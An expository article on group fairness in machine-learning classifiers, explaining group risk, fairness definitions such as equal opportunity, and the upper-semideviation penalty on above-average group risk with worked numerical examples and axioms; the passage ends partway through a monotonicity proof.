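# Group fairness in classifiers by penalising above-average group risk

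## Group risk and the main definitions of group fairness

Group fairness requires automated decisions about people to go about as well for one group, such as women, as for another, by some agreed statistical measure. Machine learning researchers study it mostly for classifiers, programs that sort loan applicants, patients or job candidates into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier can make few mistakes overall and still make many on one group. One remedy is to add a penalty for groups with above-average losses to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises (see "The penalty on above-average group risk"). The penalty is defined in terms of losses and risks, and equalising risks is only one of several competing definitions of group fairness.

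### Loss, risk and group risk

A classifier takes the features $x$ of a case, such as income and years in employment, and returns a class. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, it usually computes a score $f(x)$ and uses the sign of the score to choose the class. A loss function measures the disagreement between prediction and truth. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss, which in practice means the average loss over a set of data. Under the 0-1 loss, risk is the error rate.

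Error counts are awkward to minimise. A small change to the classifier mostly leaves the count where it was and then moves it by a whole unit, so an optimiser gets no hint of which way to go. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a convex stand-in for the count. The best known is the hinge loss of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for fitting classifiers:

$$\ell(y,f(x))=\max\bigl(0,\;1-y\,f(x)\bigr).$$

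A positive case with a score of 1.5 has a hinge loss of 0. With a score of 0.2, it is classified correctly but is close to the decision boundary, so its loss is 0.8. With a score of −0.6, it is misclassified and its loss is 1.6. Every misclassified case has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate.

A sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, divides the population into groups. Deleting it from the features does not guarantee fairness, because other features are typically correlated with it. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, keep the attribute and use it to break the risk up. The group risk $R_s$ is the average loss on the members of group $s$, and the ordinary risk is an average of these:

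$$R_s=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid S=s\bigr],\qquad \mu=\sum_s \pi_s R_s .$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the group weight, usually the group's share of the data, and $\mu$ is the average risk. The second formula is the usual training objective with its terms regrouped, and it shows how minimising average risk can disadvantage a small group. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. A classifier with group risks of 0.05 and 0.30 has an average risk of 0.075. A second classifier halves the small group's risk to 0.15 but raises the large group's to 0.07, for an average of 0.078. Minimising the average therefore selects the first. With these weights, a rise of one percentage point for the large group cancels a fall of nine for the small one, and no other term in the objective depends on how risk is divided between the groups.

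*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term representation disparity for this pattern of low overall risk and high risk for a group with a small weight. Its main example is speech recognition, which is accurate overall but systematically worse on minority accents. The disparity can also reinforce itself. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, and each new classifier is trained on those who remain. A small chance drop in one group's size makes the next classifier fit that group slightly worse, which leads more of its users to leave. After 500 rounds, there are almost no data from that group.

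### What counts as fair

In terms of risk the obvious ideal is equal group risk. Williamson and Menon count a classifier as perfectly fair when every group has the same average loss, which under the 0-1 loss means equal error rates. No finite training sample can guarantee that on new data, so their working definition asks only for a small spread among the group risks. (Whether raw risk is the right thing to compare at all is a separate matter; see "When unequal group risk is a poor guide to unfairness".)

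Better-known definitions compare the decisions themselves. Write $\hat Y=1$ for a favourable decision and $Y=1$ for a case that truly merits one.

- Demographic parity: $P(\hat Y=1\mid S=s)$ is the same for every group, so approval rates match.
- Equalised odds: the groups have the same true positive rate, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,S=s)$, and the same false positive rate, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,S=s)$.
- Equal opportunity: the groups have the same true positive rate, with no condition on the false positives.

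*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) lists these three among the four most widely used group criteria. The fourth, predictive parity, requires favourable decisions to be correct equally often in each group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without any ill will when data on the second group are scarce. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly. Both of the newer definitions allow that classifier.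 In the loan case, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to.

Equal group risk does not deliver equal opportunity. Take two invented groups of 100 applicants, in each of which 50 would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 45 | 35 |
| Would repay, refused | 5 | 15 |
| Would default, approved | 15 | 5 |
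| Would default, refused | 35 | 45 |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The classifier makes 20 mistakes in each group, so the group risks under the 0-1 loss are identical. But most of its mistakes in group A are wrongful approvals, while most in group B are wrongful refusals. A creditworthy applicant from group B is three times as likely to be refused as one from group A.

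*Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) recounts journalists' findings about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled "high risk". Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled "low risk".

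A method that evens out group risks can still aim at equal opportunity if it compares the groups within the positive class. Let $R_s^{+}$ be the group risk computed on only the truly positive members of group $s$. Under the 0-1 loss, this is the share of positives that the classifier misses, or one minus the true positive rate. In the table it is 0.10 for group A and 0.30 for group B, a difference that does not show in the full group risks. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as $\epsilon$-fair if $|R_a^{+}-R_b^{+}|\le\epsilon$. With the 0-1 loss and $\epsilon=0$, this is exactly equal opportunity.

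The equivalence is exact for the 0-1 loss but only approximate for a surrogate loss. For example, two positive cases with scores of 0.2 each have an average hinge loss of 0.8, and so do two with scores of 1.5 and −0.6, but the classifier gets both cases right in the first pair and only one in the second. Donini and colleagues use a linear surrogate for the fairness gap and show that the true gap exceeds the surrogate gap by at most an amount that depends on how far the average score of each group's positive cases is from the average sign of those scores. One can measure this difference on the data, and it was small in their experiments.

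To measure how far a classifier falls short of equal opportunity, Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-class Classification via Systemic Risk*, adopt the EO-ratio, here written for any number of groups:

$$\text{EO-ratio}=\frac{\min_s \mathrm{TPR}_s}{\max_s \mathrm{TPR}_s}.$$

An EO-ratio of 1 means that equal opportunity holds. The table above gives 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The same gap between two rates lowers the EO-ratio more when the rates are low. For example, 90% against 70% gives 0.78, while 30% against 10% gives 0.33. The standard test case on real data is Adult, a dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, compared men and women in Adult across 100 random samples. A plain SVM had an average EO-ratio of 0.833,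 and CNACR, their classifier with semideviation penalties, averaged 0.953.

According to the same paper, the ratio has two weaknesses. It uses only the groups with the highest and lowest true positive rates, so four groups with rates of 90, 90, 90 and 70% have the same ratio as four with 90, 70, 70 and 70%. People also usually report it without a margin of error. With 20 positive cases in each group, an EO-ratio of 0.85 can mean that the classifier found all 20 in one group and 17 in the other, a difference of three people.

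### Where to intervene

One can act on any of these definitions before, during or after training. Before training, one can change the data, for instance by reweighting or resampling it so that the groups are better balanced, or by transforming features that reveal the sensitive attribute. During training, one can change the objective. After training, one can adjust the predictions without changing the classifier, typically by using a different score threshold for each group. A 2024 survey by Hort and colleagues, whose figures Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite, counted 123 publications on the first approach, 212 on the second and 56 on the third.

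Changing the data works with any model, and adjusting the predictions avoids retraining. Hardt and colleagues showed that for two groups and yes-or-no predictions, the best adjustment can be found by solving a linear program with only four variables. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changing the objective typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because training then weighs the two together.

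Bechavod and Ligett illustrate the point with a small example adapted from earlier work by Woodworth and colleagues. Each person has two binary features: the sensitive attribute, which matches the true label 90% of the time, and a neutral feature, which matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only the sensitive attribute. Its error rate is 10%, but it is as unfair as a classifier can be, since everyone in one group gets a yes and everyone in the other gets a no. Adjusting those decisions afterwards can equalise the groups only by raising the error rate to 50%, which is no better than chance. Training with a strong enough fairness penalty instead produces a classifier that uses only the neutral feature and is perfectly fair, with an error rate of 20%. The example somewhat favours training with a penalty, because the yes-or-no decisions discard the neutral feature. Adjusting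 a score that still reflected that feature would do much better, although any later adjustment can use only the information that training has kept.

Within the training objective there is a further choice, between a constraint and a penalty. Write $D$ for some measure of the gap or spread between groups. A fairness constraint minimises average risk among the classifiers that keep $D$ within a set tolerance, while a penalty adds $D$ to the objective with a multiplier:

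$$\min_f\ \mu(f)\ \text{ subject to } D(f)\le\epsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_f\ \mu(f)+\lambda\,D(f).$$

In 2017 Bechavod and Ligett penalised the gaps between two groups in false positive and false negative rates. These rates, like error counts, are hard to minimise directly, so they replaced each gap with the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the decision boundary. They computed these averages over examples whose true label is negative for the false positive gap, and over those whose true label is positive for the false negative gap. The absolute value of the difference is convex in the parameters of a linear classifier. The upper semideviation, a later choice of $D$, is applied to group risks and counts only the excess above the average.

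Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recall in *Position* that, under standard conditions, the solution of a convex constrained problem also minimises the penalised objective with the right multiplier. Without convexity, such a multiplier may not exist. They give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level under 1. The penalised version, $\cos x+c\sin x$, has its minimum at an endpoint of the interval for every value of $c$, but the constrained solution lies strictly between the endpoints.

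Their other objection applies to convex problems as well. A multiplier sets how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in the gap, but the size of the resulting gap is known only after training. In an example they reproduce, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a satisfactory coefficient took seven complete training runs. Fairness researchers do much the same. The penalty baseline in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the smallest multiplier that meets the fairness condition in cross-validation.

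*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a constraint makes the optimisation problem harder but states more clearly what the designer wants. A classifier that stays within the tolerance on the training data may still exceed it on new cases. Donini and colleagues prove a bound on this excess with a term for each group. For common kinds of classifier, each term shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of positive examples from that group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept that a penalty may suit a goal that is a preference with no fixed limit.

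Dentcheva and Tian classify their method as a penalty method. Its risk measure implicitly penalises differences in group risk but places no hard limit on the gap between groups. As in other penalty methods, the penalty strength $\kappa$ therefore sets how much weight these differences get relative to overall risk. A lender who needs an EO-ratio of at least 0.9 cannot tell in advance which $\kappa$ will achieve it, and has to train the classifier, measure the ratio and try again with a different $\kappa$ if it is too low.

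## The penalty on above-average group risk

The semideviation objective is a penalised objective in which the spread $D$ is the upper semideviation of the group risks:

$$\mu+\kappa\,D_q,\qquad D_q=\Bigl(\sum_s \pi_s\,\max(0,\;R_s-\mu)^q\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

To compute $D_q$, take each group's excess over the average, $R_s-\mu$, and put zero in its place if the group is at or below the average. Then raise the excesses to the power $q$, average them with the group weights $\pi_s$, and take the $q$-th root. The root brings the result back to the scale of the risks, so doubling every group risk doubles the objective. The order $q$ can be any number from 1 upwards. At order 1 the power and the root drop out, and $D_1$ is just the average excess, with zeros for the groups that have none. The penalty strength $\kappa$ runs from 0, which gives back the ordinary average risk, to 1. (Beyond 1 the objective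 can fall when a group's risk rises; see "Why the penalty should not reward making a group worse off".)

The population is again split 90% to 10%, this time with three classifiers to choose from. A has the lowest average risk but is three times as risky for the small group as for the large one. B gives up some accuracy on the large group and lowers the small group's risk to 0.20. C has equal group risks, but only because the large group does as badly as the small one.

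| | Risk, 90% group | Risk, 10% group | Average risk $\mu$ | $D_1$ | Objective, $q=1$, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.0180 | 0.1380 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.137 | 0.0063 | 0.1433 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.2000 |

For A, the small group's risk is 0.18 above the average and the group has a weight of 0.1, so the semideviation is 0.018. B's penalty is about a third of that, but its average risk exceeds A's by more than the difference in penalties. So even with the penalty at full strength, minimising the order-1 objective selects A, which has the widest gap of the three classifiers.

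### From portfolios to groups of people

The formula comes from portfolio theory. Markowitz's 1952 model judged an investment by the mean and variance of its return. Variance penalises a return far above the mean as much as one equally far below it, and in 1959 Markowitz suggested the semivariance, which counts only the shortfalls. In 1991, Konno and Yamazaki built a model based on the mean absolute deviation.

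Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, gave the one-sided measures a firmer basis by comparing them with second-degree stochastic dominance, under which one investment beats another if every risk-averse investor who prefers more money to less would choose it. Ranking investments by mean and variance can contradict that order, but ranking them by the mean minus a multiple of the semideviation never puts the dominated investment strictly ahead, provided the multiple is at most 1. They proved this for semideviations of orders 1 and 2, and extended it to every whole-number order in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (2001).

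Investors worry about returns below the mean, but with losses the concern is values above it, so the corresponding measure is the *upper* semideviation. *Risk-Averse Classification* (Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong, 2018) applies such measures to classifiers. The uncertain loss is the error on a randomly drawn case, so the spread is among individual cases. This error is the distance from the classifier's output to the region for the correct class, and each class can have a different risk measure.

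Group fairness needs the same calculation, applied to group risks. The uncertain quantity is the risk of the group to which a randomly drawn person belongs, and the groups' shares of the population replace the probabilities of market outcomes in a portfolio. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, credits Williamson and Menon with pioneering this approach. Their framework allows different measures of spread, and their worked examples use the standard deviation and conditional value at risk, which is an average over the worst part of a distribution (see "Other ways to measure the spread of group risks").

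In *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, Almen and Dentcheva (2025) write out the order-1 semideviation objective for the units of any system, such as the branches of a firm. They apply it to disaster relief, where a central authority allocates resources to several areas. The objective compares each unit's risk with the weighted average across units, which they argue keeps the units' risks similar. Dentcheva and Tian replaced the units with the classes of a classification problem in 2025 and added groups within each class in 2026.

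All of this assumes that the designer knows each person's group during training. Where law or company policy forbids using that information, Royset recommends applying a risk measure to individual losses instead. This limits the heaviest losses, whoever bears them, but does not compare groups.

### Order 1 as a penalty on the gap

Weighted deviations from an average cancel out, so the excesses of the groups above $\mu$ add up to exactly the shortfalls of the groups below it. The order-1 semideviation is therefore half the mean absolute deviation, an identity that Vitt and colleagues also state:

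$$D_1=\sum_s\pi_s\max(0,R_s-\mu)=\tfrac12\sum_s\pi_s\,|R_s-\mu|.$$

At order 1, counting only above-average groups halves the two-sided penalty and has no other effect. The restriction changes more than the penalty's scale only at higher orders.

With two groups the formula gets simpler still. If group 1 has the higher risk, its excess is $R_1-\mu=\pi_2(R_1-R_2)$, because the average lies between the two risks at a distance set by the other group's weight. Multiplying by $\pi_1$ gives

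$$\kappa D_1=\kappa\,\pi_1\pi_2\,|R_1-R_2|.$$

Dentcheva and Tian used this form in 2026 for two groups within a class. For A, it gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018, as before.

For a given gap in risk between two groups, the order-1 penalty is proportional to $\pi_1\pi_2$. This product is largest, at one quarter, when the groups are equal in size, and it falls as the smaller group's share falls. At $\kappa=1$, a gap of 20 percentage points adds 0.05 to the objective if the groups are equally large, 0.018 if they split 90 to 10, and 0.002 if they split 99 to 1. Keeping $\kappa$ fixed when moving to a population with a smaller minority therefore weakens the penalty on the same gap.

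The order-1 penalty is also the same whichever group has the higher risk, so it does not favour minorities as such. If the 90% group had a risk of 0.30 and the 10% group 0.10, the penalty would again be 0.018.

### Effective weights

Since the objective is a combination of group risks, one can ask what weight each risk carries once the penalty is in. Let $U$ be the set of groups above the average and $P$ their total share. At order 1,

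$$\mu+\kappa\sum_{s\in U}\pi_s(R_s-\mu)=(1-\kappa P)\,\mu+\kappa\sum_{s\in U}\pi_s R_s .$$

The term with $\mu$ gives every group the weight $\pi_s(1-\kappa P)$, and the sum over $U$ adds $\kappa\pi_s$ for the groups above the average. The effective weights are therefore

$$\pi_s\bigl(1+\kappa(1-P)\bigr)\ \text{ for a group above the average},\qquad \pi_s\,(1-\kappa P)\ \text{ for any other group}.$$

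The effective weights still add up to 1, so the penalty moves weight from the better-off groups to the worse-off ones. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1 and $P$ is above 0, no group's weight can more than double. A group with 5% of the population reaches at most 0.05 × 1.95, or 9.75%, and only if it is the sole group above the average. In Dentcheva and Tian's race experiments on the Adult dataset, the groups are White (85%), Black (10%) and Other (5%). If both minority groups were above the average, the effective weights at full strength would be 72.25%, 18.5% and 9.25%, respectively.

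In the running example, the small group's weight rises from 10% to 19%, and the large group's falls from 90% to 81%. A loss of one percentage point for the large group now cancels a gain of about 4.3 points for the small group (81/19), instead of nine. Moving from A to B gains the small group ten points and loses the large group three, a gain of only about 3.3 points per point lost. For B to score better than A, the small group's effective weight would have to be above 3/13, or about 23%. Order 1 would need a $\kappa$ of about 1.45 to reach that weight, which is outside the permitted range.

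Unlike the weights in an ordinary reweighting of the data, these weights depend on the classifier. If training brought the small group's risk below the large group's, the small group would no longer be in $U$, and at $\kappa=1$ its effective weight would drop from 19% to 1%. The objective has a kink at equal risks, where the weights jump from one set of values to the other. A classifier with equal group risks can therefore minimise the objective, but generally only if lowering the large group's risk by another point would raise the small group's by more than 4.3 points. If the increase would be smaller, minimising the objective leaves a gap between the two risks.

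There is a second way to read the same weights. Dentcheva and Tian write the mean plus the upper semideviation as a maximum over probability distributions, which for group risks becomes

$$\mu+\kappa D_q=\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \pi_s\,(1+\zeta_s-\bar\zeta)\,R_s,\qquad \bar\zeta=\sum_s\pi_s\zeta_s .$$

The numbers $\zeta_s$ are non-negative boosts to the groups' weights, and subtracting their average keeps the weights summing to 1. At order 1, no boost may exceed $\kappa$. The order-1 objective is therefore the highest average risk over all mixes of the groups in which the factors multiplying any two groups' weights differ by at most $\kappa$. In the example, the factors are 1.9 and 0.9. On this reading, the penalty protects against a future population whose composition differs from that of the training data, and $\kappa$ sets how large a difference it covers.

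### Higher orders

Raising the order loosens the ceiling on the boosts. At order 2 the limit applies to their root mean square, $\bigl(\sum_s\pi_s\zeta_s^2\bigr)^{1/2}\le\kappa$, and a small group contributes little to that average, so it can have a large boost. With two groups, if the one above the average has share $p$, the semideviation is $p^{1/q}(1-p)$ times the gap, and the worse-off group's effective weight is

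$$p+\kappa\,p^{1/q}(1-p).$$

At $\kappa=1$ this gives:

| Order $q$ | Effective weight of a worse-off 5% group | Effective weight of a worse-off 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

So the limit of doubling applies only at order 1, and at order 2 a 5% group can have more than five times its share. In the running example, the small group passes the required 23% at an order of about 1.2. At order 2, the objective at full strength is 0.1769 for A and 0.1569 for B, and B's is lower for any $\kappa$ above about 0.46.

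As $q$ grows without limit, the semideviation approaches the largest single excess, and the objective approaches $(1-\kappa)\mu+\kappa\max_s R_s$. At $\kappa=1$ this limit is the worst-group risk, which is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for both B and C. The tie is a weakness of worst-group risk, because C is no better than B for anyone and seven points worse for 90% of the population. B has a lower objective than C at every finite $q$.

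With more than two groups, the order also determines how the extra weight is distributed among groups with above-average risk. At order 1 they all get the same multiplier, however far above the average they are. At higher orders a group's boost is proportional to its excess risk raised to the power $q-1$. Suppose four groups of equal size have risks of 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, for an average of 0.20. At order 1 and full strength, the two groups above the average have effective weights of 37.5% each. At order 2 the worst-off group has 56.6%, while the group at 0.25 has exactly 25%, the same as it would without the penalty, even though its risk is above the average.

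With order 2, it also matters that the penalty counts only above-average risk. For a 90/10 split, the semideviation is 0.285 times the gap if the smaller group is worse off and 0.095 times the gap if the larger group is, so the same gap is penalised three times as much in the first case.

The penalty for a given $\kappa$ depends on the order. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that the order-2 semideviation is never smaller than the order-1 semideviation and is strictly larger whenever there is any spread. For A, they are 0.057 and 0.018 respectively. Anyone comparing results at different orders therefore has to look at the effective weights.

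### Choosing the group weights

Williamson and Menon weight each group by its share of the population by default, but they allow other weights. A designer who thinks it more important to treat one of two groups well can give that group a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The chosen weights apply to both the average and the measure of spread. Equal weights treat all groups alike whatever their size. Williamson and Menon connect equal weighting with John Harsanyi's principle of justice, which takes the standpoint of an impartial observer equally likely to be in any position. Equal weighting also corresponds to the balanced error, a common measure of accuracy that averages the error rates of the classes regardless of their sizes.

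In the running example, equal weights alone change the outcome. The average risk becomes 0.20 for A, 0.165 for B and 0.20 for C, so B has the lowest average before any penalty. Adding the order-1 penalty at full strength raises A to 0.25 and B to 0.1825 and leaves C at 0.20.

| Objective at $\kappa=1$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, population shares | **0.1380** | 0.1433 | 0.2000 |
| Order 2, population shares | 0.1769 | **0.1569** | 0.2000 |
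| Unlimited order, population shares | 0.3000 | **0.2000** | **0.2000** |
| Order 1, equal weights | 0.2500 | **0.1825** | 0.2000 |

Weighting groups equally also has drawbacks. In a sample of 1,000 people from this population, each member of the small group would count nine times as much as a member of the large one, and 27 times as much with the order-1 penalty at full strength. The small group's risk is also estimated less precisely, because it has only 100 people in the sample. If the true error rate is 20% in both groups, the measured rate has a standard error of four percentage points for the small group and 1.3 for the large one. Putting heavy weights on small groups therefore makes the classifier fit sampling noise.

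Equal weights also make the result depend on how the designer defines the categories. If the categories are White, Black and Other, the people in Other have a third of the total weight. Splitting Other into two categories raises their combined weight to a half. If the weights are population shares instead, splitting a group into parts with the same risk changes neither the average nor the semideviation.

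Population shares also need to be estimated. In their 2025 method, Dentcheva and Tian take the class weights either from prior knowledge of the distribution or from the sample. Prior knowledge is better if the data were collected unevenly, because weights taken from the sample would give an underrepresented group too little weight in the objective.

The relevant share also changes when the comparison is within one class, as equal opportunity requires. Dentcheva and Tian then weight each group by its share of that class. A group with 10% of loan applicants may have only 4% of those who would repay. Its weight in the comparison of true positive rates is then 0.04, and order 1 can raise this to no more than 7.84%. A low rate of positive cases thus makes the penalty weaker for the group whose qualified members are hardest to learn about. (How the penalties within and across classes fit together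 is the subject of "Building and minimising the objective with several classes and groups".)

### The pairwise form

Dentcheva and Tian state in their 2026 paper that the order-1 objective simplifies to a penalty on the gaps between pairs of groups. In the notation used here, they equate $D_1$ with two expressions in turn:

$$\sum_i\pi_i\sum_j\pi_j\max(0,R_i-R_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i\neq j}\pi_i\pi_j\,|R_i-R_j| .$$

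Neither equality holds in general. For example, three groups of equal size with risks of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average risk of 0.2. Only the first group is above the average, by 0.1, so the semideviation is 0.1/3, or 0.033. The expression with the maximum is 0.044, and the one with absolute values is 0.089.

The values 0.044 and 0.089 differ because the larger one counts each pair of groups twice. In a sum over all $i\neq j$, the maximum is zero whenever group $i$ is better off than group $j$, so each pair contributes once, but the absolute value is the same in both directions, so each pair contributes twice. If the absolute value is summed only once per pair, the two expressions agree. For two groups they then also equal the semideviation, and the two-group formula that Dentcheva and Tian give later in the same paper is correct.

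The difference between 0.033 and 0.044 does not depend on how the pairs are counted. A group's excess over the average is a weighted sum of its gaps to all the groups, $R_i-\mu=\sum_j\pi_j(R_i-R_j)$. The semideviation adds these gaps, so negative ones offset positive ones, and then replaces a negative total with zero. The pairwise form replaces each negative gap with zero before adding. The order makes no difference for the groups with the highest and lowest risk, because each one's gaps to the other groups all have the same sign. The middle group's risk is 0.1 above one group's and 0.1 below the other's, so its excess is zero, but the pairwise form still counts the gap to the lower-risk group, which adds 0.1/9, or 0.011. The two quantities are equal only when the group risks take at most two different values.

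With each pair counted once, the pairwise sum is a known measure of spread, which Ogryczak and Ruszczyński define as Gini's mean difference. They credit Yitzhaki with showing in 1982 that it, too, is consistent with stochastic dominance. Adding it to the average risk gives the higher of the group risks of two people drawn at random, averaged over all such draws. If the middle group in the example were just below the average, the order-1 semideviation at full strength would give the three groups effective weights of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, from worst off to best off, while Gini's mean difference would give 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Only Gini's mean difference would then distinguish between the two better-off groups.

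The double-counted version is harder to defend, because at $\kappa=1$ it gives the three groups weights of 7/9, 3/9 and −1/9. The negative weight means that raising the best-off group's risk would lower the objective, which the limit on $\kappa$ is meant to prevent. Anyone who implements the penalty from that line of the paper would have to halve $\kappa$ to rule out negative weights, and would still be minimising something other than the semideviation.

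The error probably does not affect the experiments. The 2026 paper's algorithm finds the effective weights by maximising over the permitted boosts, as in the formula with $\zeta$ above, and never uses the pairwise expression. The 2025 paper gives the objective without the faulty simplification, and Almen and Dentcheva write its order-1 case correctly, comparing each risk to the weighted average.

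## Why the penalty should not reward making a group worse off

Suppose two groups of equal size have risks of 0.10 and 0.20. Training could close the gap by lowering the higher risk, or by producing a classifier that makes more mistakes on the better-off group until both risks are 0.20. Philosophers call the second change levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making one group worse off while no group gains.

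Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is widespread because most fairness measures capture only the disparity between groups. Methods that reduce such a measure tend to improve performance for the disadvantaged group but also degrade it for the advantaged one. In cancer detection, worse performance can mean missing more people who have cancer. Mittelstadt et al. object only to losses that help no one else. If one group's loss makes another's gain possible, the trade-off may be worth making.

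A strict fairness constraint can force levelling down. Of the three classifiers compared in the previous section, only C has equal group risks, so requiring equal risks means choosing C, even though B is better for the large group and no worse for the small one. The semideviation objective is lower for B than for C. This follows from one of the conditions that Williamson and Menon place on such objectives.

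### Seven axioms

$Z$ is the list of group risks, and $\rho(Z)$ is the score that training minimises. Williamson and Menon call $\rho$ a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms. The examples of failure below are invented, and their groups are equal in size unless stated otherwise.

- Convexity: mixing two lists of risks gives a score no higher than the same mixture of their scores. This helps to keep training tractable. The median group risk fails. With three groups, (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0) both have a median of 0, but their average, (0.15, 0.15, 0), has a median of 0.15.
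- Positive homogeneity: doubling every risk doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor. The units of the loss then have no effect on which classifier wins. The average plus the variance fails. Between A and B in the running example, it selects A if the risks are fractions and B if they are percentages.
- Monotonicity: if no group's risk rises, the score does not rise. The average plus twice the standard deviation fails, because it falls from 0.25 to 0.20 when risks of 0.10 and 0.20 become 0.20 and 0.20.
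- Lower semicontinuity: if a sequence of lists all score at most $C$, so does their limit. This is a technical condition that avoids trouble with limits. A fixed fine for any group risk of 0.20 or more fails, since 0.19, 0.199 and 0.1999 all escape the fine and their limit does not.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every risk adds the same constant to the score, because it leaves the unfairness unchanged. The average plus the ratio of the highest to the lowest risk fails. Adding 0.10 to risks of 0.10 and 0.20 cuts the ratio from 2 to 1.5.
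- Aversity: unequal risks score strictly more than their average, so that unfairness always costs something. The plain average fails, with a score of 0.20 both for risks of 0.05 and 0.35 and for risks of 0.20 and 0.20.
- Law invariance: the score depends on how much of the total weight has each level of risk, and not on which group it is. A penalty that applies only when women have the higher risk fails, because swapping the risks of men and women changes the score.

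Williamson and Menon regard positive homogeneity as desirable but not essential, and hold that relaxing any of the other conditions causes problems. Lower semicontinuity needs no separate check here, because convexity implies continuity when there are finitely many groups and the scores are finite. Rockafellar (2007) points this out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*.

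The first five axioms define a coherent risk measure, a notion from finance, so Williamson and Menon's corollary that every fairness risk measure is coherent mostly restates their definition. The corollary is useful in practice because several decades of results on coherent measures then apply. The semideviation objective satisfies all seven axioms for $0 < \kappa \le 1$, and only monotonicity sets an upper limit on $\kappa$.

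### When a mean plus a penalty is monotone

Any such score splits into the average risk and a remainder that measures spread:

$$\rho(Z)=\mu+D(Z),\qquad D(Z)=\rho(Z)-\mu .$$

Here $D$ includes any multiplier, such as $\kappa$. Williamson and Menon take from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2013) a theorem that this is a one-to-one correspondence between well-behaved risk measures and well-behaved measures of deviation. The theorem also gives the condition for monotonicity: $\rho$ is monotone exactly when

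$$D(Z)\le \max_s R_s-\mu\quad\text{for every } Z .$$

Since $\rho=\mu+D$, the condition means that the score cannot exceed the worst-group risk. Monotonicity requires this. If we raise every group's risk to that of the worst-off group, all the risks are equal and the score is that risk. If the original score had been higher, making groups worse off would have lowered it, which monotonicity forbids.

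For the converse, suppose no group is worse off under $Z'$ than under $Z$. Convexity and positive homogeneity imply that the score of a sum is at most the sum of the scores, so $\rho(Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z'-Z)$. The score of $Z'-Z$ cannot exceed its largest entry, which is at most zero, so $\rho(Z')\le\rho(Z)$.

Many familiar objectives break the rule. Han, Wang and Wu (2025) note that mean-deviation models, which are standard in finance and optimisation, are in general not monotone.

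### The limit on the penalty strength

The case for the semideviation objective can now be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. If one classifier leaves no group worse off than another classifier does, and leaves at least one group better off, its score should not be higher.
2. A monotone measure guarantees this.
3. The semideviation objective is monotone for every $\kappa$ from 0 to 1.

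Levelling down therefore can never lower the semideviation objective when $\kappa$ is at most 1. The first premise is a moral claim and the second restates the definition of monotonicity, so only the third needs proof.

At order 1 the proof follows from the effective weights derived in "The penalty on above-average group risk". A group above the average always has a positive weight. Any other group has the weight $\pi_s(1-\kappa P)$, where $P$ is the total share of the groups above the average, and this is negative only if $\kappa P$ exceeds 1. Since at least one group is always at or below the average, $P$ is at most $1-\pi_{\min}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share. No weight can therefore be negative as long as

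$$\kappa\le\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}} .$$

The objective never decreases along a straight line from one list of group risks to another in which no group's risk is lower. This is because the objective is continuous, and its slope on each stretch of the line is a sum of non-negative weights times non-negative changes in risk.

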